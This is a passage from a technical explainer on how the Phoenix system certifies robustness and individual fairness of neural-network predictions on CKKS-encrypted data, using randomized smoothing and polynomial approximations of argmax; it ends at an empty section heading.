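# Certifying robustness and fairness of a private model's predictions with fully homomorphic encryption

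## Encrypted inference, randomized smoothing and individual fairness

Private inference means running a machine-learning model on data that the model's owner cannot read. Suppose a company sells online access to a neural network it has trained to detect disease in medical scans. A hospital wants a diagnosis for a patient without showing the company the scan, and the company does not want to hand over the network, which is its product. Online lending raises the same problem, because the applicant's income and debts and the lender's scoring model are all private.

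Both customers may want a guarantee along with the prediction. A slight change in a scan, from measurement error or from a patient tampering with the image to obtain compensation, can flip an ordinary network's diagnosis. The hospital would therefore like a guarantee that no such change would have altered this diagnosis. The applicant would like a guarantee that someone with a nearly identical financial record would have received the same decision. Such a guarantee about a single prediction is called a certificate. *Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference* (Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) uses these two cases to motivate Phoenix, a system that computes certificates on encrypted data. Certificates also help the company, which can show an auditor that its decisions meet a stated standard and refer the cases that fail to a human.

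Privacy and certification are hard to combine because the usual ways of computing a certificate need operations, such as comparing two numbers, that the encryption does not support.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry demonstrated the first such scheme in 2009, according to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026). *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) lists the four algorithms that make up a scheme: key generation, encryption, evaluation and decryption. The hospital generates a public key, which encrypts, and a secret key, which decrypts and never leaves the hospital. It encrypts the scan x and sends the result, a ciphertext, to the company. The company evaluates its network f on the ciphertext to get a new ciphertext containing f(x), which it sends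 back for the hospital to decrypt.

This works because each operation on ordinary numbers has a counterpart on ciphertexts. If ⊗ is the counterpart of multiplication, then

Dec(Enc(x) ⊗ Enc(y)) = x · y,

and anyone can carry out ⊗ without the secret key.

Most work on encrypted neural networks uses CKKS (named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song), a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. Its security comes from small random errors that encryption adds to the data. *Understanding the Error Sensitivity of Privacy-Aware Computing* (2025) explains that these errors turn a relatively simple problem into an intractable one, called Learning With Errors. The errors also make the arithmetic approximate, so the decrypted result differs slightly from the exact one.

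CKKS rests on Ring-LWE, a structured version of the problem. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that attacks some forms of Ring-LWE. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), notes that Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream scheme of this family. Anthropic's result therefore doesn't bring a company with today's computers any closer to reading the hospital's scan. The quantum attack on the current US standards, which are built on related problems, needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far out of practical reach.

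A CKKS ciphertext holds a whole vector of numbers, each in its own slot. The number of slots is N/2, where N is a power of two that sets the size of the ciphertext. Jovanović and colleagues give 2¹⁵ as the usual minimum for N, which makes room for 16,384 numbers. The server has three operations on these vectors:

- Addition adds two vectors slot by slot.
- Multiplication multiplies two vectors slot by slot. The second vector may be another ciphertext or a list of plain numbers that the server knows, such as the weights of its network.
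- Rotation shifts every number a given number of slots to the left or right, and numbers that fall off one end reappear at the other.

If a ciphertext contains [a, b, c], for instance, rotating it one slot to the right gives [c, a, b], and multiplying the result by the plain vector [2, 3, 1] gives [2c, 3a, b]. Rotation lets the server combine numbers in different slots. To sum the four slots of [a, b, c, d], the server rotates by two and adds, which gives [a+c, b+d, a+c, b+d], then rotates by one and adds again, so that every slot holds the full sum. The server can compute the weighted sums in a neural network layer with steps like these. Packing also lets it process many inputs at once, which matters for a method that classifies the same scan many times.

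CKKS limits how many dependent multiplications a computation can perform in sequence. It stores each number as an integer by multiplying it by a large scaling factor Δ and rounding. The product of two such integers carries the factor Δ², so the server rescales after each multiplication, dividing by about Δ. Each rescaling uses one of a fixed number of levels, and when none remain, no further multiplication is possible. Additions and rotations use no levels. The length of the longest sequence of dependent multiplications is the computation's multiplicative depth. The expression ab + cd contains two multiplications but has depth one, because neither depends on the other. Computing x⁸ by squaring three times has depth three. Providing more levels makes the whole computation slower, so designers of encrypted programs try to keep the depth low.

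Bootstrapping restores used-up levels without revealing the data. In 2022 Jovanović and colleagues avoided it as "largely impractical", a judgement that is now dated. Köstler and Guimarães (2026), in *TUTTI*, put the conventional procedure at about nine seconds on a single processor core for 32,768 numbers, or 1.09 seconds on 32 cores. Their own method refreshes 4,096 numbers in 46 to 83.4 milliseconds on 192 threads and leaves between one and nine levels for further work. But they observe that private inference systems either avoid bootstrapping by involving the client or spend most of their running time on it, so depth remains the main source of overhead.

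The other restriction is on the kind of program that can run. An encrypted computation is a fixed circuit of additions, multiplications and rotations. The server cannot choose which step to run based on whether x is greater than zero, because it cannot see x. It also cannot compute the comparison exactly, because additions and multiplications produce only polynomials, which change smoothly, while the result of a comparison jumps from no to yes at a single point.

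That rules out ReLU, the function max(0, x) that many networks apply between their layers. Kern and colleagues study replacing ReLU with a polynomial, often of high degree, that approximates it only over a chosen interval of inputs. It takes less computation to train the network with a simple polynomial from the start, without trying to imitate ReLU. Jovanović and colleagues follow earlier work in using c₂x² + c₁x, where training sets the two coefficients along with the weights. Written as x(c₂x + c₁), this learned square function has a depth of only two.

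The last step of classification, argmax, raises the same difficulty. A network gives each class a raw score, or logit, and argmax picks the class with the largest one. Many encrypted systems avoid this step by returning the encrypted logits and letting the client find the largest. A server that has to count how often each class is picked over many runs cannot leave argmax to the client.

### Local robustness and randomized smoothing

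Local robustness makes the hospital's demand precise. Let F be a classifier, x an input written as a list of numbers, and δ a list of changes to those numbers. F is locally robust within radius R around x if there is a class k such that

F(x + δ) = k for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R.

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, usually with the ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale with images whose pixels have 256 brightness levels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A change of norm 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 levels, a hundred pixels by 25 levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

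Testing attacks cannot establish such a property, because a better attack might succeed where others failed, and attackers have broken many defences that looked sound in tests. A certificate has to cover every δ at once. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a certificate as a yes-or-no rule that is sound but not complete. A "yes" means that no change within the radius alters the prediction. A "no" may mean that such a change exists, or only that the method could not rule one out.

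One family of methods traces the effect of all possible changes through the network, layer by layer. These methods need the network's weights, usually have to be adapted to its architecture, and take a lot of computation when the network is large. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies the majority class with a statistical test.

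The starting point is an ordinary network f, the base classifier. From it Cohen and colleagues define a new classifier g, the smoothed classifier:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to output when Gaussian noise ε, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, is added to the input. A small shift of x moves the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap and the class probabilities cannot change much. The certificate gives a guarantee for g but not for f.

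Its radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius, the distance from x within which g's prediction cannot change. The value p is a lower bound on the probability that f assigns the top class to a noisy copy of x, and it must exceed one half. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to a number of standard deviations. There is no radius when p is one half, because Φ⁻¹(p) is then zero, and the radius grows without limit as p approaches 1.

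Cohen and colleagues derive the formula by asking how bad f could be. All that the server knows about f is that it gives the top class with probability at least p around x. Among all classifiers for which this is true, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud shifts by δ has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the top class after the shift is

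Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The top class keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which happens when the expression in the outer brackets is positive, or equivalently when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the two-class case, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the worst classifier could exist.

If the noise has σ = 0.5 and the top class has a probability above 0.75, the radius R is 0.5 × 0.674, or about 0.34, because three quarters of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.674 standard deviations above its mean. On an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an adversary could change one pixel by about 86 of its 255 levels, or a hundred pixels by up to 8 levels each, without changing the prediction of g. The radius would be 0.64 for a probability of 0.9 and 1.16 for a probability of 0.99.

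Doubling σ would double R if p stayed the same, but heavier noise makes the input harder to recognize, which lowers p. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as both correct and stable within a radius of 0.5, using σ = 0.25. For a radius of 3, the best noise level was σ = 1, and the share fell to 12%. They trained the base classifiers on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images classifies the noisy copies poorly.

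Nobody can compute the probability of the top class exactly for a realistic network, so the method estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues compute a lower confidence bound on the probability and report whatever radius follows. The version that Jovanović and colleagues adopt fixes the radius R beforehand and tests whether the prediction reaches it. The formula, turned round, gives the probability that the top class must exceed, τ = Φ(R/σ). On unencrypted data the procedure then runs as follows:

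1. Make n₀ noisy copies of x, classify each with f, and take the most frequent class k as a guess.
2. Make n fresh noisy copies, classify them, and count the votes for k.
3. Run a one-sided binomial test. Suppose that the true probability of k were only τ, and calculate the chance of seeing at least as many votes for k as step 2 produced.
4. If that chance is at most α, a small number chosen in advance, return k with the guarantee that g is constant within R. Otherwise abstain, which means giving no certificate.

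Step 2 uses fresh copies because a class can win the first round partly by luck, and its votes from that round would then overstate its probability. The guess can come from any method, because a wrong guess will almost always fail the test and lead to abstention. The procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most α.

In the example, τ is 0.75. Let α be 0.001. If the server classifies 100 fresh copies, k needs 89 votes, because with 88 the chance in step 3 is 0.00103, just above α. With 100,000 copies, k needs only about 75,400 votes, barely more than three quarters. A small sample therefore makes the method abstain on many stable inputs. It also limits the radius. Cohen and colleagues show that even if all the votes agree, the method can conclude only that the probability is at least α^(1/n). For σ = 0.5, that limits the radius to about 0.75 with 100 copies and about 1.9 with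 100,000.

Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Each certificate took 15 seconds for a small colour image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, on one GPU without encryption. Recent methods need fewer runs of the network, but Zargarbashi and colleagues still describe about 2,000 runs per input as typical, and as often too much computation for deployment. Each run takes far longer under FHE.

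Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate of robustness establishes only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct or that the input is genuine. Someone who has altered a scan so that the network misreads it may receive a certificate for the wrong diagnosis. Cullen, Montague and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. At σ = 0.5, every scan would get a radius of 0.34, although the diagnoses would be meaningless. The hospital still learns from a certificate that small measurement errors did not decide the result, but it has to judge the network's accuracy separately.

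### Individual fairness

The loan applicant's demand has a similar form. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a fair classifier treats similar people similarly. They let M(x) be the probabilities with which person x receives each possible outcome, and they assume a function d(x, y) that measures how much two people differ for the purpose at hand. M is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

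D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Mathematicians call a bound of this type a Lipschitz condition. Suppose there are two outcomes, approval and refusal, and two applicants lie at distance 0.1. With the simplest choice of D, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points.

Most classifiers do not draw lots. For them Jovanović and colleagues write the condition as

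d_y(F(x₁), F(x₂)) ≤ L · d_x(x₁, x₂),

where d_x is the distance between two people, d_y the distance between their outcomes, and L a positive constant that sets how strict the condition is. If d_y is 0 for equal outcomes and 1 for different ones, two people whose distance is below 1/L must receive the same decision, because any difference would break the bound. For one particular applicant, this amounts to local robustness, with a measure of similarity between people in place of the distance between images. Randomized smoothing can therefore certify fairness as well. Such a certificate covers only the pairs that include this applicant, whereas the original definition ranges over all pairs.

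Individual fairness depends on a measure of similarity that mathematics does not supply. *Fairness Through Awareness* leaves the choice to people outside the company, such as a regulator or a civil rights organization, and asks that the measure be public and open to revision. It describes access to a justified measure as one of the most challenging parts of its framework. Subtracting one record from another is not enough. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, whose records differ greatly but who may have a similar risk of stroke.

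The main alternative to individual fairness is group fairness, which compares whole groups. One version, statistical parity, requires that the people who receive a favourable outcome have the same demographic make-up as the population. Dwork and colleagues construct cases that satisfy parity but are still blatantly unfair to individuals. Individual fairness excludes those cases, but a useless model can also satisfy it, such as one that refuses every loan applicant.

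### Honest and dishonest parties

Whether encryption protects the hospital depends on what the company might do. In cryptography, a semi-honest party follows the agreed protocol but tries to learn secrets from everything it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol, for example by running a different computation from the one it promised. FHE stops a semi-honest company from reading the scan, but on its own it gives the hospital no evidence that the company ran the right network. FHE also doesn't encrypt the network, which is hidden from the hospital only because it stays on the company's server. The definition of robustness concerns a different adversary, a person or faulty instrument that alters the scan before the hospital encrypts it.

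Another cryptographic tool, two-party computation, lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Here the hospital would contribute the scan and the company its model's weights. Jovanović and colleagues object that such protocols typically need heavy communication, require the client to stay online throughout and reveal the network's architecture. They add that smoothing multiplies the communication because it runs the network many times.

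A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lender could use one to convince an applicant that a particular hidden model produced the decision, or that the decision meets a fairness condition, without disclosing any of the model's weights.

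## How Phoenix computes a robustness certificate on encrypted data

Phoenix runs the smoothing test of Cohen and colleagues on a server that cannot read the input. The client encrypts one image and uploads it as a single ciphertext. The server then makes noisy copies of the image, classifies them, counts the votes and tests the result, all under encryption and without further input from the client. It sends back one ciphertext, which the client decrypts to learn the predicted class and whether the prediction passed the test.

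The smaller of the two image networks that Jovanović and colleagues test classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It takes an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and outputs ten logits, one for each digit. It has two layers of weights, with 32 units between them and a learned square function in place of ReLU. The noise has σ = 0.5, and the certificate is for a radius of 0.34. The server uses 32 noisy copies of the image to guess the class and 128 fresh ones to test the guess. The public code, eth-sri's *Phoenix*, runs both the client's and the server's steps for any MNIST test image.

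### Copying the image and adding noise

Jovanović and colleagues set N = 2¹⁷, which gives each ciphertext 65,536 slots. The client's image fills 784 of them, and the rest contain zeros. To copy the image, the server rotates the ciphertext and adds the result to the original, which produces two copies in different slots. Each further rotation and addition doubles the number of copies.

The server divides each ciphertext's slots into 32 blocks of 2,048, one for each noisy copy. The 128 copies for the vote therefore fill four ciphertexts, and the 32 copies for the guess fill a fifth.

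Next the server draws separate Gaussian noise for every copy and adds it. The noise is not encrypted, but this reveals nothing about the image, because both the original pixels and the noisy sums are encrypted. CKKS allows a server to add plain numbers directly to a ciphertext, which takes less computation than any other operation it offers. The smoothing noise is unrelated to the tiny random errors that make CKKS secure.

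### Running the network on 32 copies at a time

For a network layer with two inputs, s₁ and s₂, and two outputs, the server computes the weighted sums as

[a, d] · [s₁, s₂] + [b, c] · [s₂, s₁] = [as₁ + bs₂, cs₁ + ds₂],

where a, b, c and d are the weights and the dots multiply slot by slot. The server multiplies the inputs by one list of weights, rotates them by one slot, multiplies by another list and adds the two results. Larger layers need more rotations. Jovanović and colleagues take their version of this method from GAZELLE, an earlier system for private inference.

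However, a rotation shifts the whole ciphertext, not each block separately, so pixels from the neighbouring block would slide into the slots where the image's own pixels should reappear. To prevent this, each block contains two consecutive copies of its image. When the numbers shift left, the beginning of the second copy moves into the last slots of the first, as if the image had rotated by itself.

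Every block goes through the same weights, so one pass classifies 32 noisy images and five passes classify 160. Most encrypted services handle one input at a time and cannot use the slots this way.

After a pass, each block contains ten logits and many leftover values. The server multiplies the ciphertext by a mask, an unencrypted list with ones where the logits are and zeros elsewhere, then uses rotations to gather the logits of all 128 voting copies into one ciphertext. The mask uses one level, but gathering the logits lets the server run argmax once for all 128 copies instead of once for each of the four ciphertexts.

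### Approximating the sign function

The server now has 128 encrypted lists of ten logits and has to find the largest logit in each. It can compare two numbers a and b using the sign of a − b, which is 1 if a is larger, −1 if b is larger and 0 if they are equal. A single polynomial needs a very high degree to closely approximate the sign function's jump at zero. *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (2024), which uses a single polynomial, gives the number of multiplications as roughly the square root of the degree.

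Cheon, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Efficient Homomorphic Comparison Methods with Optimal Complexity*, reach a high degree more cheaply by applying a simple polynomial over and over, with each output serving as the next input. The simplest one they use is

f₁(x) = (3x − x³)/2.

This polynomial leaves −1, 0 and 1 unchanged and moves every other number between −1 and 1 away from zero. Starting from 0.5, four rounds give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Starting from −0.5, they give the same numbers with a minus sign.

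f₁ belongs to a family that Cheon and colleagues derive from three requirements. The polynomial must treat positive and negative numbers symmetrically. It must leave 1 unchanged. And its slope must be proportional to (1 − x²)ⁿ, so that the curve flattens out near 1 and −1 and values settle there quickly. A larger n means fewer rounds but more multiplications in each. The total is smallest for n = 4, which gives a polynomial of degree nine:

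f₄(x) = (35x⁹ − 180x⁷ + 378x⁵ − 420x³ + 315x)/128.

f₄ is slow near zero, where it multiplies numbers by only about 2.5. Cheon and colleagues therefore use another polynomial of degree nine, g₄, for the early rounds, because it multiplies small numbers by about 5.7. g₄ brings positive numbers into the range from 0.75 to 1 and keeps them there, but it does not settle at 1, so f₄ takes over for the later rounds. From a starting value of 0.01, three rounds of g₄ give 0.057, 0.320 and 0.990. f₄ alone would need six rounds to get past 0.75.

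Two precision parameters, φ and ψ, describe what the combination promises:

- If x lies between φ and 1, the output lies between 1 − 2^(−ψ) and 1.
- If x lies between −1 and −φ, the output lies between −1 and −1 + 2^(−ψ).

The approximation is guaranteed to be accurate only for inputs whose absolute value is between φ and 1, and more rounds of g₄ make φ smaller. ψ measures how close the output comes to 1 or −1, and more rounds of f₄ make it larger. Errors can be much worse for inputs above 1 or below −1. For example, g₄ turns 2 into about 11,900, and the next round would produce a far larger number.

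The gain from f₄ follows from an inequality that Cheon and colleagues prove for x between 0 and 1:

1 − f₄(x) ≤ 16(1 − x)⁵.

After the rounds of g₄, a positive value is at most 1/4 away from 1. One round of f₄ reduces that distance to at most 16 · (1/4)⁵ = 2⁻⁶. A second round reduces it to at most 16 · (2⁻⁶)⁵ = 2⁻²⁶, or about one part in 67 million.

Their proof of convergence covers repeated use of f₄ alone. The general formula for how many rounds of g₄ are enough depends on two properties that they checked numerically but did not prove. This is less of a problem for Phoenix, because anyone can directly check the output range of one fixed polynomial for one fixed φ.

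Later methods need less depth. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Approximation of Sign Function by Composite Polynomial for Homomorphic Comparison*, proposed a composition that they describe as practically optimal. *Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Image Gradient Computation Based on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) still uses the older f and g because they are simpler to implement, though it notes that another composition has the optimal depth.

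### Finding the largest logit

Jovanović and colleagues compute argmax from signs by comparing every logit with every other one and adding up the results. The logits must first lie between 0 and 1, so that their differences lie between −1 and 1. The server ensures this by rescaling the weights of the network's last layer, which uses no extra level. As Jovanović (2022) notes in *Reliability Guarantees on Private Data*, the server cannot inspect the encrypted logits, so Phoenix has to assume that they stay within fixed limits and that no two are too close.

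The paper works through an example with four classes and the logits [0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1]. The result should be the one-hot vector [0, 1, 0, 0], which has a 1 in the position of the chosen class and 0 everywhere else.

The server starts by placing a copy of the logits after the original:

[0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1].

As with the images, the copy makes a rotation of the whole ciphertext act like a rotation of the four logits. The server then rotates the list to the left by one, two and three slots. Each time it subtracts the rotated list from the original and applies the sign approximation to the differences. In the four slots that matter, the values are:

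| Rotation | Rotated logits | Original minus rotated | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 slot | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | −0.1, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| 2 slots | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, −0.3 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 3 slots | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

Adding the three lists of signs gives the scores [1, 3, −1, −3]. A logit's score is the number of logits smaller than it minus the number larger than it. The largest of the four logits scores 3, and the second largest scores 1. With c classes, these two scores are always c − 1 and c − 3. The server therefore knows the highest score in advance, but not which slot it will appear in.

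It remains to turn the winning score into 1 and all the others into 0:

1. The server multiplies the scores by 1/6 and subtracts 1/3, which gives [−1/6, 1/6, −1/2, −5/6]. This moves zero to the midpoint between the winner and the runner-up, so that only the winner is positive.
2. It multiplies by a mask that sets all the unused slots to zero. Otherwise the leftover values there could grow out of control in the next step.
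3. It applies the sign approximation again and gets [−1, 1, −1, −1].
4. It halves these values and adds one half, which gives [0, 1, 0, 0].

For general c, the two constants in step 1 are 1/(2c − 2) and (c − 2)/(2c − 2). The unused slots are zero after step 2 but end up at one half, so later steps that need them to be zero have to mask them again.

With ten classes, the server makes nine comparisons and then applies the final sign step. These two uses of the sign function need different settings. In the comparisons, two logits may be very close together. For the MNIST network, Jovanović and colleagues want a correct answer whenever the logits differ by at least 0.0056 on a scale of 140. After rescaling, φ is 0.0056/140 = 0.00004, which requires six rounds of g₄. One round of f₄ is then enough to bring each sign within 1/64 of the right value. Nine such errors add up to at most 0.14, which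 is too small to confuse a score of 9 with a score of 7.

The final sign step has an easier input, because the winner and the runner-up lie about 0.05 on either side of zero. Two rounds of g₄ separate them. But this step also needs two rounds of f₄, because its errors add up over all the votes. The client rounds the total to a whole number, so the combined error must stay below one half. One round of f₄ would be accurate enough for at most 64 copies, but the MNIST network uses 128. Two rounds are accurate enough for more than a million.

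Repeating low-degree polynomials greatly reduces the number of multiplications. A comparison applies seven polynomials of degree nine in sequence, which together form a polynomial of degree 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. Cheon and colleagues count four multiplications for each polynomial, so 28 in all, whereas an arbitrary polynomial of that degree would need on the order of 2,000. The nine comparisons are independent, so the server can run them in parallel, and together they add only the depth of a single comparison.

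The number of comparisons still grows with the number of classes. *SecPE* (2025), which combines a language model's answers to several prompts under encryption, describes the rotate-and-compare method as very inefficient when there are many classes, and instead compares each value only with the maximum.

Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, use a method called CutMax that needs no comparisons. It subtracts the mean from all the values, divides by a multiple of the standard deviation, adds 1 and raises the results to an odd power, which makes values above the mean grow and those below it shrink. With a divisor of 5 standard deviations and a power of 11, one round on the four logits above raises the ratio of the largest to the second largest from 1.3 to 5.3. After three or four rounds, usually only one value is clearly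 above zero.

Avitan and colleagues report that CutMax is 24 to 35 times faster than earlier methods at choosing a language model's next word from tens of thousands of candidates. Phoenix would probably gain much less, because with ten classes there are far fewer comparisons to save. Phoenix also needs a firm limit on the error in each one-hot vector, because the certificate depends on the vote count. Avitan and colleagues prove that CutMax converges if the top two values are far enough apart, and that proof could be a starting point for such a limit.

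### Guessing the class from averaged logits

Argmax has now turned each of the 128 voting copies into a one-hot vector. The server adds these vectors to get an encrypted list of ten vote counts.

The test also needs a guess, the class k whose votes it will examine. The plaintext procedure gets this guess from a preliminary vote. Under encryption, that would take one argmax to turn the logits of the 32 preliminary copies into votes and another to find the class with the most votes. The second would have to wait for the first, so the depth of argmax would be added to the computation twice.

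Jovanović and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut called soft preliminary counting. The server averages the logits of the preliminary copies instead of taking their votes, then applies argmax once to the average to get a one-hot vector for k. This argmax does not depend on the one for the 128 voting copies, so it adds nothing to the depth.

Averaging the logits can favour a different class from voting, because a few very large logits can outweigh many small ones. Suppose that 90% of the noisy copies give class A a logit of 1 and class B a logit of 0, and the other 10% give A a logit of 0 and B a logit of 20. A wins 90% of the votes, but the average logits are 0.9 for A and 2 for B, so the server guesses B. B then gets about 13 of the 128 votes, and the server abstains. If the server had guessed A, the roughly 115 votes for A would have been enough for a certificate.

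With the shortcut, the client may therefore miss a certificate that a preliminary vote would have given. False certificates don't become more likely, because the votes still come from fresh copies. If the guess is wrong, another class is at least as probable as k, so k has a probability of at most one half. For the MNIST network, a certificate requires at least 112 of the 128 votes. A class with a probability of one half would reach 112 votes less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

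A false certificate is more likely to come from a correct guess, when k is the most probable class but its probability is too low for the stated radius. The test limits the chance of this error to α, which is 0.001 here.

### The statistical test as a subtraction

For the MNIST network, the test's threshold τ is 0.76. The radius alone would require 0.75, and Jovanović and colleagues add 0.01 to allow for errors in the encrypted comparisons. To run the binomial test on an encrypted vote count v, the server would have to approximate the incomplete beta function, which is hard to build from additions and multiplications.

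The server can avoid that because it chose the number of copies, τ and α, and the chance that a class with probability τ gets at least v votes falls steadily as v rises. Before it receives any image, it can search, using unencrypted numbers, for the smallest v that passes. For the MNIST settings this is 112, since the chance of at least 112 votes is 0.00088, just below α, and the chance of at least 111 is 0.0019, which is above α. The server then only needs to test whether v − 111 is positive.

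The server subtracts 111 from all ten vote counts and multiplies the result by the one-hot vector for k:

answer = (one-hot vector for k) · (vote counts − 111).

The multiplication sets every slot to zero except the one for k. In the paper's smaller example, three classes have the vote counts [2, 3, 9], the passing count is 6, and the guess is the third class. Subtracting 5 gives [−3, −2, 4], and multiplying by [0, 0, 1] gives [0, 0, 4].

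The client decrypts the answer, rounds each entry to the nearest whole number and looks for one that is not zero. If the MNIST image shows a seven and 120 of the 128 copies vote for seven, the client finds a 9 in the slot for seven. The positive sign means that the smoothed classifier is certified to return seven for every image within a distance of 0.34. With 105 votes, the client would find −6, which means abstention. If all ten entries are zero, the top class got exactly 111 votes, which also means abstention. The server can send the radius and the total error bound (an upper limit on the probability that a certificate is false) unencrypted.

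The client makes the final comparison with zero after decryption, when it is trivial, so even when the procedure abstains, the client still sees the guessed class and how many votes it fell short by. The server could hide both by rescaling the answer and applying the sign approximation once more. Jovanović and colleagues left this step out because it would have increased the depth.

### Adding up the multiplicative depth

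The server does all of this without bootstrapping, so the ciphertext has to begin with enough levels for the whole computation. Jovanović and colleagues give the total depth as

2(n_lin + n_act) + 4(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄) + 3.

Here n_lin is the number of weight layers and n_act the number of activation layers. The numbers of rounds of g₄ and f₄ are d₁ and d₂ in the comparisons, and d₃ and d₄ in the final sign step. The MNIST network has two weight layers and one activation layer, and its values of d₁ through d₄ are 6, 1, 2 and 2, a total of 11. Its depth is 2 × 3 + 4 × 11 + 3 = 53.

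| Part of the computation | Calculation | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2 × 3 − 1 | 5 |
| Mask for gathering the logits | | 1 |
| Argmax | 4 × 11 + 1 | 45 |
| Mask for the guess, then multiplication by the vote counts | | 2 |
| Total | | 53 |

Each round of g₄ or f₄ uses four levels, and the extra level in argmax is for the mask before the final sign step. Rescaling the scores and the final signs uses no levels of its own, because the server builds those multiplications into the polynomial coefficients.

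Argmax thus accounts for 85% of the depth. A preliminary vote would have required a second argmax and raised the total from 53 to 98, which is why Jovanović and colleagues call the depth without soft counting prohibitive. Enlarging the network adds less depth. Each extra weight layer and activation would add four levels, so the three-layer network they use for colour photographs has a depth of 57.

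The depth of argmax also slows down the steps before it. Each level adds about 50 bits to the modulus, which limits the size of the integers in a ciphertext, so with 53 levels the modulus starts at about 2,700 bits. The neural network uses only five levels, but the server has to run it on these large ciphertexts so that enough levels remain for argmax. With today's faster bootstrapping, a server might instead start with fewer levels and restore them along the way.

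### Why the server does the smoothing

A client could do most of this work itself. It could add noise to copies of its image, encrypt them and ask the server only for the logits. After decrypting the logits, it could find the largest one in each list, count the votes and run the binomial test. The encrypted computation would then include only the neural network and have a depth of 5 instead of 53.

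Jovanović and colleagues reject this design mainly because the company is responsible for the guarantee. A client that runs the smoothing sets the noise level and the threshold, and could choose unsuitable values by mistake or on purpose. In lending, such a client could use the service to obtain unfair predictions, and the company could no longer show an auditor that its decisions meet a fairness standard. The client would also have to send more data, and the company would find it harder to change the settings later. The client would receive the logits too, which make the company's model easier to copy than the predicted class alone would.

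These reasons are good when the certificate has to satisfy a regulator or an auditor, but weaker when a hospital only wants to know for itself whether a diagnosis is stable. If the company were willing to release the logits, the hospital could do the smoothing itself and get a valid certificate with far less encrypted computation and no approximate argmax.

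## Where Phoenix's certificate is weaker than one computed in plaintext

Phoenix's statistical test keeps false certificates to at most one query in 1,000, as the plaintext test does, but only if the server counts the votes correctly. The approximate argmax can fail on some logits, and the server cannot detect when it does. Jovanović and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of such a failure in advance and add it to the test's error rate, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. Phoenix also uses far fewer noisy copies and much smaller networks than current plaintext systems, so it issues fewer certificates, and their radii are smaller.

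### The reliability theorem

Jovanović and colleagues state two conditions on the logits, with fixed limits Z_min, Z_max and D:

- The range condition requires every logit to lie between Z_min and Z_max.
- The difference condition requires any two logits of the same noisy copy to differ by at least D.

For the MNIST network, Z_min is −80, Z_max is 60 and D is 0.0056. When both conditions hold, argmax picks the right class for every noisy copy, and the remaining errors are small enough that the client's rounding removes them.

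A false certificate can then arise in three ways. The server may count the votes correctly, but the noise may have favoured the guessed class by luck, which happens with probability at most α. A logit may fall outside the range, with a probability of at most β_R. Or two logits may come too close in too many of the copies, with a probability of at most β_D. The chance that at least one of these things happens is no greater than the sum of the three, whether or not they are related. The sum is the total error bound:

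ξ = α + β_R + β_D.

The reliability theorem bounds the probability that Phoenix returns a false certificate by ξ, with 90% confidence. For the MNIST network, ξ is 0.0028, of which 0.001 comes from the test and 0.0018 from the two conditions. For the network that classifies colour photographs, ξ is 0.0120, and more than 90% of it comes from the conditions.

These figures are pessimistic in that the sum counts every violation of a condition as a false certificate, although many violations leave the result unchanged.

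The theorem leaves out the small random errors of CKKS itself, so ξ is optimistic in that respect and is strictly a bound only for the approximate computation carried out in exact arithmetic. Jovanović and colleagues remove the largest component of these errors with a known technique and cite earlier work in which the other components rarely mattered. The omission is probably minor, because CKKS errors could change a comparison that meets the difference condition only if they were about as large as the smallest permitted gap between rescaled logits, 0.00004.

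### Choosing the limits

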